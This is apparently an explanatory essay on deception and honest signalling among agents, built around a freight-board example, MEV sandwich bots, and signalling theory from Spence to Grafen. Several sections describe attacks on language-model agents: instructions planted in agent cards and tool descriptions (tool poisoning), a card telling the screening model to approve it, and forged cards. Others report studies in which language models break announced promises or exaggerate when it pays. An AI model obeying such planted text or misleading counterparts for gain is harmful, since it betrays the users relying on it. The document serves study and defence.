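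Three cooperating AI agents then try to reconstruct the photograph. One searches for an image whose code would match the intercepted signal, another judges whether the result looks like a face, and the third uses an image generator to clean up promising candidates. In simulations, the eavesdropper succeeded more than 75% of the time once the signal was about three times as strong as the noise.

That is a high rate, but the eavesdropper had the encoder and knew it was looking for faces. It is less clear how well the method would work on a mixture of invoices, maps and schedules. The image generator may also add plausible details that were never in the original. Still, a code is not secret if former users can keep the encoder, so agents that share internal representations should treat them as readable by anyone who has had access to the same model.

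### Reading other people's trades

Eavesdropping programs already make money on public blockchains. Ethereum, a blockchain on which people trade digital tokens, keeps submitted transactions in a public waiting area called the *mempool* until somebody adds them to a block. According to CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024), trading bots search the mempool for profitable trades and sometimes pay the firms that assemble blocks to put transactions in a particular order. The profit available from ordering transactions is called *maximal extractable value*, or MEV.

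One common method is the *sandwich*. A bot that sees a large purchase waiting buys the same token just before it, lets the purchase push up the price, and sells immediately afterwards. This is a form of front-running, or trading ahead of an order known to be coming.

Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, and sets its price by a common rule that keeps the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays in 100 ether leaves 1,100 ether and 909.1 tokens in the pool, and so receives 90.9 tokens. With a bot in front, the same order goes differently:

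1. The bot pays 100 ether and receives 90.9 tokens.
2. The trader pays 100 ether, but now receives only 75.8 tokens.
3. The bot sells its 90.9 tokens for 118 ether.

The bot has made 18 ether, and the trader has received 17% fewer tokens for the same money. The bot could harm her because her order was an honest signal of exactly what she was about to do.

The trader is worse off than the carrier in one respect, because an order sent through the mempool has to be public before anyone can execute it, whereas a carrier can keep quiet and phone its regular customers. She can cap her loss by setting a limit on the price she will accept, or she can use a private channel.

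### Baiting the bots

A bot that acts automatically on what it reads can also be deceived. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited this weakness to take about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds.

The bots seemed well protected. A bot submits its purchase, the trader's order and its own sale as a bundle, which is supposed to run in exactly that order or not at all. An intermediary called a relay normally keeps a block's contents sealed from *validators*, the operators who take turns adding blocks to the chain, until they sign a commitment to publish the block unchanged. Bait alone would therefore have cost the bots nothing.

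BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, a German report on the case, describes how the brothers got round this. They placed eight bait purchases in the mempool, timed for when their own validator would propose the next block, and the bots built sandwiches around them. The brothers then signed a deliberately faulty commitment. The relay failed to check it properly, which let them see the bots' trades in advance. They published a different block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of their own. The bots drove up the price and the brothers sold to them at the top. The bots were left with nearly worthless tokens, partly because the brothers had seen their trades in advance.

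The network fined the validator 1 ether for signing two blocks. That was worth about $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*. The gain was nearly 14,000 times as large, so the fine fell far short of Mittal's condition that deception should cost more than it brings in.

US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the jury could not agree and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. She acquitted them on 16 November 2026, and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) says her decision also provides for closing the case.

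Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to its recipient. Clarke found none, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026). The bait orders gave the bots no promise of a place in any particular bundle, and the chain executed them less than a minute later. The faulty signature was not material either, because the relay never checked the false fields, so they did not affect its actions.

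Clarke distinguished the case from *spoofing*, where traders place orders they intend to cancel. Rules on regulated markets forbid this, so placing an order there implies that it is genuine. Ethereum had no comparable terms of use. Clarke ruled only on the charges brought and, as Protos' *Code is Law* notes, did not decide whether the brothers' behaviour was moral or broke some other law.

The bait was still deceptive under the previous section's definitions. The brothers wanted the bots to buy, and the bots acted as though the bait purchases would follow directly after their own, which the brothers knew was false. An operator who wants such conduct to have legal consequences would be wise to state in the board's terms what senders commit to when they post.

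Bait makes false alarms more frequent and increases the eavesdropper's loss from each one. If the rival on the freight board lost 40 instead of 4 by acting on a bait post, it would need about 87 genuine posts in 100 to break even. Only 80 in 100 are genuine now, so it would do better to stop acting on them.

A carrier that posts imaginary trucks to bait a rival could also mislead shippers, who read the same posts on the freight board. A shipper that books one of these trucks will be left with its pallets on the dock, even though the lie was meant for the rival. Bait on Ethereum is less likely to mislead bystanders, because it is aimed at bots and most ordinary traders don't act on other people's pending orders.

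## How do agents mislead others with false or copied signals?

A shipper that books an imaginary truck has acted on a post it didn't check, whether the carrier posted the truck to bait a rival or to steal a deposit. A false carrier can also get a booking by overstating its skills, posing as a carrier the shipper already trusts, putting instructions for the shipper's language model in its own description, or altering an honest carrier's message before it arrives. Each method exploits a different assumption by the shipper.

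### Overstating a skill

The receiver assumes that an agent's description matches what the agent does, so a carrier without a truck can mislead it by listing "book pallet space" in its agent card. A carrier with one old van can also call itself the most reliable on the route.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulations of agent cards into ten kinds. They report that claims such as "94.7% accuracy" and "industry-leading" can raise a card in an orchestrator's ranking. They also describe skills that look harmless individually but do harm in combination, and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions offered by a weather assistant.

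Malicious tools can mislead language models by boasting in their descriptions. In tests with *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing MCP security, a malicious tool whose description called it the best option succeeded in more than 70% of runs. However, the researchers ran each attack only ten times, and 7 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

A card can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had hidden functions but whose cards listed only harmless ones. They adapted the official A2A sample system, in which a host agent hands work to three remote agents, for travel, healthcare and finance. They placed one agent with hidden functions among the honest ones. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

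The system never detected the intruder, so the attack's success rate was 100% in all three fields. The samples are demonstrations and probably contain nothing that compares an agent's behaviour with its card, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. A more informative measure is the system's score on harmless tasks, which fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

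### Impersonating another agent

Here the receiver assumes that a card belongs to a known agent because it looks like that agent's card. A false carrier that copies a respected firm's name, skills and wording but changes only the address receives the bookings meant for that firm.

Li and colleagues tested whether models could pick out a genuine card from among ten near-copies written by a language model. The five models failed about 82% of the time on average, and Grok 4 did best.

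A model choosing blindly among the eleven cards would fail 91% of the time, so these models picked the genuine card about twice as often as they would have by guessing. A real directory would seldom hold ten forgeries of the same card, and with only one forgery, a blind guess would be right half the time. The 82% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often impersonation would succeed in practice.

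The test does show that reading a card closely is a bad way to tell who published it. When the researchers repeated the test on ANP, another agent protocol, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. That is worse than guessing, perhaps because the forgeries were more polished than the original. Li and colleagues recommend cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its card, which would let the shipper's agent check a signature and ignore the style.

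### Giving orders in a description

Receivers also tend to treat a description as if it contained no instructions. An orchestrator usually puts a card's text into the same input as its user's request, and a language model can't reliably distinguish the sentences it should obey from the rest. A false carrier could exploit this by writing in its card that shippers must register every booking with it first, including bookings with other carriers.

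In MCP systems this attack is known as *tool poisoning*. According to *MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests for it, the attacker puts a malicious instruction in a tool's description so that the agent takes it for a required step in using the tool. The instruction takes effect while the agent is still planning, so it can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The success rate dropped sharply when the researchers moved the wording of attacks on other kinds of text into tool descriptions, so malicious instructions there seem to work best when they look like part of the tool's documentation.

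The *MCPXKIT* tests included an attack in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different, legitimate tool. This attack also succeeded in more than 70% of runs. Checking only the tools that an agent calls would miss some attacks, because the harmful text may be in the description of a tool that the agent has read about but not called.

A second language model can screen descriptions before the orchestrator reads them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a filter that checks a card's format, searches its text for suspicious patterns and then uses a model to assess its meaning. They tested nine models on 260 artificial cards, and the filter caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, depending on the model. When the researchers inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards.

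Those last figures are good, but false alarms would still outnumber real attacks if attacks were rare. If 100 of 10,000 cards were malicious, the filter would catch 97 of them and also flag about 168 honest cards, so nearly two thirds of the agents it held back would be honest. The judge is also a language model reading text that an attacker wrote, and in one of the ten kinds of manipulation the attacker instructs the judge to approve the card.

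### Altering messages in transit

An honest sender's message may be false by the time it arrives. Somebody who controls a link between a carrier and a shipper could change "Friday" to "Thursday" in the carrier's offer, or replace the carrier's bank details. The receiver assumes it is reading what the sender wrote.

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents often exchange messages without strict checks on who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, adds that the receiver needs to know a message's origin and purpose as well as its sender.

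Signatures are much more useful against altered messages than against a false carrier, because the carrier's signature no longer matches if anyone changes the day. Without a signature, the honest carrier is likely to take the blame. The shipper waits at the dock on Thursday, no truck arrives, and the shipper's agent records that the carrier failed to turn up.

### Robots that lit up away from the food

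In all four of these routes, somebody sets out to cheat. Agents can also come to deceive others when deception benefits them, even if nobody has instructed them to.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, showed this with the kind of simulated robots described in the previous section. They formed groups of either ten genetically identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and let either the best individuals or the members of the best groups reproduce. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations each time.

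| | Best individuals reproduce | Best groups reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Useful signals | Useful signals |
| Unrelated robots | Deceptive signals | Useful signals |

Identical robots under group selection usually evolved to light up near the food and to approach blue light. In 8 of the 20 runs, they instead lit up near the poison, and in 7 of those 8 they avoided the light. Robots that signalled at the food scored about 260 on average, compared with 197 for those that signalled at the poison.

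Only unrelated robots under individual selection became deceptive. In all 20 runs they tended to light up far from the food, and their groups scored lower than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. These lower scores are the best evidence that the lights misled other robots, since useless lights should have made little difference.

A robot that leads an identical robot to food helps copies of its own genes, and under group selection it raises the score that its own reproduction depends on. An unrelated robot competing individually has neither reason to help, and it gains if the others go elsewhere, because only eight of the ten robots can feed at once.

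Carriers on the freight board are like the unrelated robots, because each earns its own money and loses when a competitor gets the booking. An operator who trains several agents could remove much of their incentive to deceive each other by rewarding them for their joint result, but this won't help with other operators' agents. Companies also don't train language models by breeding the winners of a contest over 500 generations, so the robot experiment shows that competition can produce deception, but not how likely that is in other systems.

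### Do language models break promises when it pays?

In two sets of experiments from 2026, language models played games with cheap talk, in which each player announces what it will do but may then do something else.

In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets 5 − 2 = 3 points. A diner who announces "cheap" but orders the expensive dish gains 5 points of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra cost of 6, or 1.2, for a net gain of 3.8 points. The other four each lose 1.2. If everyone does this, each gets 10 − 8 = 2.

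Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, ran this and five other games once each on nine models. The prompts asked the models to maximise their payoff and did not mention lying. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of situations. When a model could gain from a departure without harming the group, it made such a departure 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it could gain at the group's expense.

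The researchers assigned the announcements and told each model what it had "publicly announced", so the 56.6% is not quite a rate of lying. A model that ignores a promise it never made may only be following its instruction to maximise its payoff. For most of the 20,428 broken promises examined, another model rated the reasoning as showing little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten-round games in groups of five. The models wrote a private plan, made their own announcements and then acted. They broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announcements in a game where the whole group's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, but it broke 61.9% of them in a game where somebody has to volunteer to give up some reward. GPT-5.2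 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma.

In the combinations where agents broke the most announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. This looks like deception in the ordinary sense, though a model's written plan may not reflect how it reached its decision.

A broken announcement can also be harmless. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. All five players did this and earned 2.99 points each, almost the full 3. The GPT-5.2 players broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2 points each. Anyone who knew to reverse Llama's announcements could also have predicted its orders correctly 98.4% of the time.

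Playing repeated rounds made some models more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. But when the researchers mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting payoff differences appeared immediately and lasted for all ten rounds. A shipper's agent that has learned how reliably one model keeps a promise to arrive on Friday therefore can't assume that another model is equally reliable.

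### Models that exaggerate by exactly their bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found evidence in the other direction in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They tested eight models on a classic game by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender knows a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver tries to guess ω, but the sender wants the guess to be higher than ω by a bias b. On the freight board, ω could be the share of trips on which a carrier arrives on time, and b how much the carrier wants shippers to overestimate that share.

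Both sides know b in this game, so a carrier can't gain by simply adding b to every report, because shippers would subtract it. In Crawford and Sobel's solution, the sender gives only a range. The largest number of ranges that can work is

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For b = 0.12, N is 2 and the dividing line is at 0.26. A carrier below the line says "low", the receiver guesses the middle of that range, 0.13, and a carrier above the line says "high", which leads to a guess of 0.63. A carrier at exactly 0.26 would like a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

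The models revealed far more than the theoretical solution predicts. At b = 0.12, their messages scored 0.82, compared with 0.18 in theory, on a scale from 0 (the receiver learns nothing) to 1 (the receiver learns everything). The models mostly stated ω + b, so a receiver who knows b can subtract it to recover ω. Asking a model to maximise its payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the ones trained to reason gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. So these models can be strategically vague when prompted, but they seldom are otherwise.

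The models revealed a reassuring amount, but the number they stated was still false, and the receiver avoided harm only because it knew the bias. A shipper would rarely know a carrier's bias. If half the carriers added 0.12 and half told the truth, a shipper that subtracted the average of 0.06 from every report would be wrong about every carrier.

### Deception or overconfidence?

A carrier's agent that claims 95% punctuality when the true figure is 80% may be lying or mistaken. Under the intention-based definition given earlier, it deceives only if it doesn't believe the claim.

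One way to tell deliberate exaggeration from misjudgement is to change what the sender can gain and see whether its claim changes. A misjudgement should persist even when the sender has nothing to gain. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that every model reported ω accurately when b was 0 and exaggerated more as b grew. An agent also reveals deliberate exaggeration if it claims 95% to shippers but plans its own routes on the basis of 80%.

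Neither test is conclusive. If a company has trained its agent on sales material so that it sincerely overrates itself, the agent will make the same claim whatever the stakes, and the company will still profit. The lack of awareness in the one-round games makes this harder, because an agent may mislead others in its own favour without writing down that it is doing so.

### How bad carriers drive out good ones

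False signals also harm carriers that never send them. George Akerlof's argument about used cars, which Mittal applied to agent cards, gives a numerical example of how this happens.

Suppose half the carriers provide a service worth 100 to a shipper. The other half often arrive late or not at all, so their service is worth only 20. Shippers can't tell the two kinds apart, so they will pay at most the average, 60. A trip costs a good carrier 70, so good carriers leave. Shippers then notice that only poor carriers are left, and the price falls to 20.

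The good carriers could have provided a service worth 100 at a cost of 70, so every trip they don't make wastes 30. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same argument to groups of AI agents and points out that a seller who misleads a buyer earns more from that sale at the expense of the whole market.

With more grades of quality, the market can collapse in steps. If there are equal numbers of carriers worth 100, 60 and 20, the average is again 60 and the best carriers leave, which lowers the average to 40. If a trip costs the middle group 50, they leave too, even though a shipper that could recognise them would pay 60.

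The market avoids this collapse if enough carriers are good. When good carriers are worth 100 and poor ones 20, the good ones stay as long as the average is at least 70, which requires them to make up at least 62.5% of the market. If 8 in 10 carriers are good, as on the freight board, shippers will pay up to 84. Good carriers then stay, but they earn 14 per trip instead of the 30 they could earn if shippers recognised them.

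Publishing test results may not be enough to stop sellers from misleading buyers. In the market studied in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), some poor AI systems score well on outside tests, and their sellers willingly publish the scores. Buyers can tell good systems from poor ones only if sellers also disclose how well each system's performance carries over to other tasks.

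A buyer of expert advice may never learn whether it was good, whereas a shipper finds out whether the truck came. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that such buyers can't discipline bad experts by choosing better ones.

### Why receivers go on believing

Receivers can keep responding to signals even when some are false. In 17 of the 20 runs, the deceptive robots were still attracted to blue light after 500 generations, although it now tended to come from places without food.

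Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction is left over from the early generations, when random flashing was a useful cue to the food. Deceptive flashing evolved later and exploited it. Consistent with this explanation, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, though slowly.

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, modelled what happens when both sides keep adapting. A sender sees a coin toss and reports the result, and wins if the receiver guesses wrong. The receiver wins if it guesses right. Players copy more successful players in their own role. If x is the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe them, then in a very large population

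- x changes in proportion to x(1 − x)(2y − 1);
- y changes in proportion to −y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

In this game, lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe what senders tell them, and belief declines once more than half of senders lie. When fewer than half of receivers believe, a sender does better by telling the truth, because most receivers will assume the opposite. Honesty then spreads, and receivers do better by believing again. The cycle repeats indefinitely, so there are always some receivers who believe false reports.

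In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycle, and each role settles on one strategy. The role with less at stake is more likely to win, because players with more at stake change strategy faster and so tend to settle first. The slower side can then adopt whichever strategy beats theirs.

This model describes pure conflict, where a sender never wants the receiver to be right. Interests usually overlap more, so listening can be worthwhile even if some messages are false. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. With messages, both players chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often, and the average payoff rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, in games that paid between 0 and 5. Part of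 this gain comes from an unusual baseline, in which two of the four models switched actions almost every round.

On the freight board, a shipper's agent has to weigh the good bookings against the bad. Suppose a genuine booking is worth 15 to the shipper and a false one costs it the 40 that the false carrier takes. If a share q of posts is genuine, believing them pays as long as

15q > 40(1 − q),

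or q is above about 0.73. At the current 0.8, the shipper gains 4 per booking on average, so it does better to believe every post than to ignore them all. False carriers could grow from 20% to 27% of the board before shippers had a reason to stop.

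## When does cost keep a signal honest?

Shippers' caution does little to keep false carriers off the freight board, because shippers gain by believing every post until more than a quarter of posts are false. A cost can do more if it burdens false carriers more than honest ones.

### Spence's condition

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) illustrates this with education. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. If studying is harder for less productive people, a degree can reveal the difference even when the course teaches nothing useful.

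Suppose agents can complete test jobs in public, and that each job costs a capable agent 1 and an incapable agent 3, because the incapable one needs more attempts. A signal of size s, meaning s completed jobs, then costs s or 3s. Being believed is worth 40 to either type. The capable agent gains from the signal if

40 − s > 0, so s < 40,

and the incapable agent loses by it if

40 − 3s < 0, so s > 13.3.

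| Jobs completed (s) | Capable agent's gain | Incapable agent's gain | Who would do the jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | Both |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | Only the capable |
| 50 | −10 | −110 | Neither |

If shippers believe only agents that have completed 20 jobs, then capable agents do the jobs, incapable ones don't, and shippers judge both types correctly. This is a separating equilibrium, and any s between 13.3 and 40 would support one. The condition makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is also stable for shippers to ignore the jobs and for agents not to do them.

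An equal cost would not distinguish the two types here. If each job cost both types 1, both would do 20 jobs and neither would do 50. An equal cost can work only if honest senders gain more from being believed, as a hungry chick gains more than a well-fed one from the same worm. On the freight board, false carriers gain more, because a booking is worth 40 to them and 10 to an honest carrier. A posting fee of 15 would drive off the honest carriers and leave only the false ones.

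Separation can also cost more than it is worth, as Autor explains in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*. Suppose 8 in 10 agents are capable and that, without test jobs, shippers treat every agent as average, so each earns 0.8 × 40 = 32. With the smallest signal that separates the types, a capable agent keeps 40 − 13.3 = 26.7 and an incapable one gets nothing. Even the capable agents are worse off, but if one stopped doing test jobs while the others continued, shippers would assume it was incapable. Shippers gain by avoiding bad bookings, so whether the test is worthwhile overall depends on how much those bookings would have cost them.

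### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden that only a strong male can carry and survive. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how he extended this into a rule for all communication: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Zahavi held that waste itself makes a signal convincing, and that signals evolve by a separate process that favours waste over efficiency.

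Many biologists doubted this until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, a male of quality q grows a signal of size a, and females infer from a that his quality is p. His fitness w(a, p, q) depends on all three. If A(q) is the males' rule for choosing a signal and P(a) the females' rule for reading it, the males' rule is stable when

w(A(q), P(A(q)), q) ≥ w(a, P(a), q) for every a and q.

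In Grafen's equilibrium, no male can do better by growing a different signal, given how females interpret signals, and no other rule for interpreting them would make the females' average error less harmful. Grafen assumed that a larger signal reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. There, better males grow larger signals, females judge them correctly, and signalling reduces honest males' fitness. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right.

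### Do honest senders have to pay?

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own model. Males in the model signal honestly because exaggerating would cost a low-quality male more than he would gain, which is the same condition Spence gave. That condition doesn't depend on how much signalling costs an honest male.

In the test-jobs example, a signal separates capable agents from incapable ones whenever it costs a capable agent less than 40 and an incapable one more than 40. A signal that costs them 35 and 38 is very wasteful but doesn't separate them. If the signal costs an incapable agent 45, it separates them perfectly even if a capable agent earns 5 by sending it. For example, a carrier might fit its trucks with trackers that save more in fuel than they cost. It could then publish the tracking data at a profit, while a carrier without trucks would have to fake the data.

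Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove the point for signals that vary continuously. Suppose a chick begs for an amount of food z, and its parent would want to give ẑ if it knew the chick's condition q. The chick's benefit B(z) is still rising at ẑ, so it is tempted to ask for more. The researchers add a function T for what begging costs or brings:

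T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels the benefit of asking for slightly more, and the third turns any departure from ẑ into a loss. Near ẑ, the chick's total fitness B + T is then

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²,

which peaks at the honest request, z = ẑ, as long as ε is positive. D(q) is what an honest chick pays or earns by begging. It can be negative, zero or positive, because it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak.

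In this account, Grafen's signals are costly because he also assumes that cost always rises with the size of the signal, and that the lowest-quality male sends no signal and bears no cost. Every higher-quality male must therefore bear some cost.

The proof is convincing, but it describes fitness only for requests close to the honest one, so it doesn't rule out a large lie that benefits the signaller. A false carrier's lie is large, so an operator should compare the lie's total gain with its total cost, as in Spence's example.

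Critics have since gone further. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) reject the handicap principle outright and explain both honest and deceptive signals by *trade-offs*, where more of one benefit means less of another. They also warn that effort is not necessarily a loss. A bird that uses energy on a display may raise more young because of it, just as a carrier's advertising may pay for itself. Peacocks also fit Zahavi's principle poorly, since males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones.

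### An experiment with students

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer made half of the senders high quality and half low quality. A sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

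The researchers varied whether the "high" symbol cost a high-quality sender 100 forints, cost nothing, or paid 100. They also varied the extra cost of choosing that symbol over the other one, which was zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 200 for high-quality senders and 1,500 for low-quality ones. Each group of students played three of the nine resulting versions of the game, each for 20 rounds.

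| Extra cost of the "high" symbol | Senders whose symbol matched their type | Receivers who followed the symbol | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Same for both types | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Higher for low quality | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

Receivers had a real advantage over guessing only in the condition in the last row. The amount high-quality senders actually paid did not significantly affect honesty. 60.3% of senders were honest when the symbol cost them money, 57.0% when it was free and 59.4% when it earned them money.

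This supports the critics, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect of price, because the price paid by high-quality senders varied by only 200 forints while the gap between the types varied by 1,300. Students also changed roles every round, which gave them a reason to establish honest signalling, since they would benefit from it as receivers.

No version of the game completely separated high-quality senders from low-quality ones. In the last rounds of the games with unequal costs, about 65% of high-quality senders used the "high" symbol, and over 90% of low-quality senders avoided it. Receivers were right 58% of the time, but would have been right 71% of the time if they had simply followed the symbol. An operator who introduces a good signal should therefore also tell shippers' agents what it means, because they may be slow to work it out.

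### The reply from costly signalling

Grafen co-wrote the best defence, *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018). He and his co-authors accept that honest signals can be low-cost. They argue that both low-cost and extravagant signals are honest because faking them is costly, and that a theory of costs can predict which kind will evolve.

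In one model of mate choice, each male has a tail length that would be best for him if no female were looking, and this natural length rises with his quality. If it rises steeply, a poor male has to grow a tail far too long for him in order to pass as a good one, so good males hardly need to exaggerate. If it rises gently, faking is easy, and good males have to grow tails much longer than their natural length to stand out.

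If the strength of female preference and the penalty for an unsuitable tail are both set to 1 in the model, a male well above the minimum quality exaggerates by about 1/β, where β is the slope of the natural relationship. This multiplies his fitness by exp(−1/(2β²)), so he loses about 12% of it when β = 2, 39% when β = 1, and 86% when β = 0.5.

Zahavi's defenders have given up his claim that honest signals must be wasteful, and his critics accept that faking must bring no net benefit. They still disagree, partly about what "cost" means, but also about how often honest animals bear heavy costs. There is some evidence on both sides. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a paper on signalling among learning programs, cites an experiment in which blue jays kept signalling honestly when the cost of signalling was high and stopped when it was low. That result is consistent with both views if the high cost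 also removed the net benefit of faking.

Measuring the cost of honest signals in animals can't settle whether cost keeps them honest. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* points out that the cost of begging might rise sharply only where begging becomes dishonest. To detect that rise, researchers would have to make chicks exaggerate their need, but well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily.

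For agents, the slope β is the most useful idea in this debate. A board should ask for evidence reliable carriers already produce and false ones don't, such as maintenance records or months of tracking data. A signal created for the purpose, such as the test jobs, makes honest carriers do extra work.

### Signals that are honest most of the time

A signal that costs too little to separate capable agents from incapable ones can still carry some information. Suppose agents need to complete only 10 test jobs, which cost a capable agent 10 and an incapable one 30, and half of all agents are capable. If shippers trusted every agent that did the jobs, all the incapable agents would do them too. As in the last section, a shipper gains 15 from a good booking and loses 40 on a bad one, so it would stop booking. But if shippers didn't trust any agent that did the jobs, no agent would do them.

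Between these extremes is a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which some senders cheat and receivers believe some signals:

- Shippers believe an agent that has done the jobs with probability 0.75. An incapable agent then expects 0.75 × 40 − 30 = 0, so it is indifferent about cheating.
- Incapable agents do the jobs with probability 0.375. The share of capable agents among those that have done them is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375) = 0.727, at which a shipper is indifferent about booking.

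Capable agents always do the jobs, because they expect a net gain of 0.75 × 40 − 10 = 20. A shipper who sees that an agent has completed the jobs raises its estimate that the agent is capable from 50% to 73%, and a shipper who sees no completed jobs can conclude that the agent is incapable.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated begging chicks and their parents to compare how often complete and partial honesty evolve. Chicks could use a high-cost signal, a low-cost one or none. The high-cost signal could support complete honesty, and the low-cost one only partial honesty. In each of 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game, they estimated how often evolution would lead to each result. Partial honesty was more likely in the vast majority of versions.

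This makes partial honesty a serious alternative to Zahavi's account, but the result depends on drawing the costs and benefits at random, which nature doesn't do. The simulation also had no mutation or chance events. Kane and Zollman add that a hybrid equilibrium can look like full honesty with some noise. The students' mistakes don't look like a hybrid, though, because high-quality senders in a hybrid always signal, and about a third of the high-quality students didn't. Cheating also cost low-quality students more than the prize.

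On a board where half the agents are capable, the hybrid serves both capable agents and shippers poorly. A capable agent's expected gain is 2s while the signal is too small to separate the types and 40 − s once it is large enough, so the gain peaks at s = 13.3. An operator unsure of the exact figure should err on the high side, because each job too few reduces a capable agent's gain by 2, while each job too many reduces it by only 1. Shippers gain nothing on average from the hybrid but earn 15 on each booking once the types separate.

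### Fees and proof of work

The simplest way for a board to impose a cost is to charge for each post, but an equal charge can't separate the carriers on the freight board.

*Proof of work* requires the sender to spend computing instead of money. The sender has to find a number that solves a puzzle based on its message, which takes many attempts, but the receiver can check the answer almost instantly. This has the same weakness as a fee and adds another. Someone with specialised or stolen computers can solve the puzzles more cheaply than an honest firm with an old server, so the burden may be heavier for the honest firm. The computing is also wasted, whereas an operator can spend a fee on checking posts.

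Both are useful against floods of messages. Suppose a spammer sends a million posts and earns an average of 0.001 from each. A charge of 0.01 per post turns its profit of 1,000 into a loss of 9,000. An honest carrier that posts ten times for each booking pays 0.1 in charges and earns 10. An equal charge works here because the honest sender gains far more from each message than the spammer does. It would not stop a false carrier that can take 40 with one post.

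### A deposit on the freight board

A deposit costs an honest carrier little because it gets the money back. Suppose each post requires a deposit D, which the board returns when the truck turns up. The board catches a false post with probability 0.25, in time to stop the shipper's payment, and keeps the deposit. A false carrier then expects

0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × D = 30 − 0.25D,

which is negative if D is more than 120. If the board caught the false carrier only after it had taken the money, the carrier would keep its 40 in every case and the deposit would have to exceed 160.

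The board will also make mistakes. If it wrongly keeps 2% of honest carriers' deposits, an honest carrier expects to lose 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 per post. That leaves 7.6 of the 10 it earns from a booking, so it will still post.

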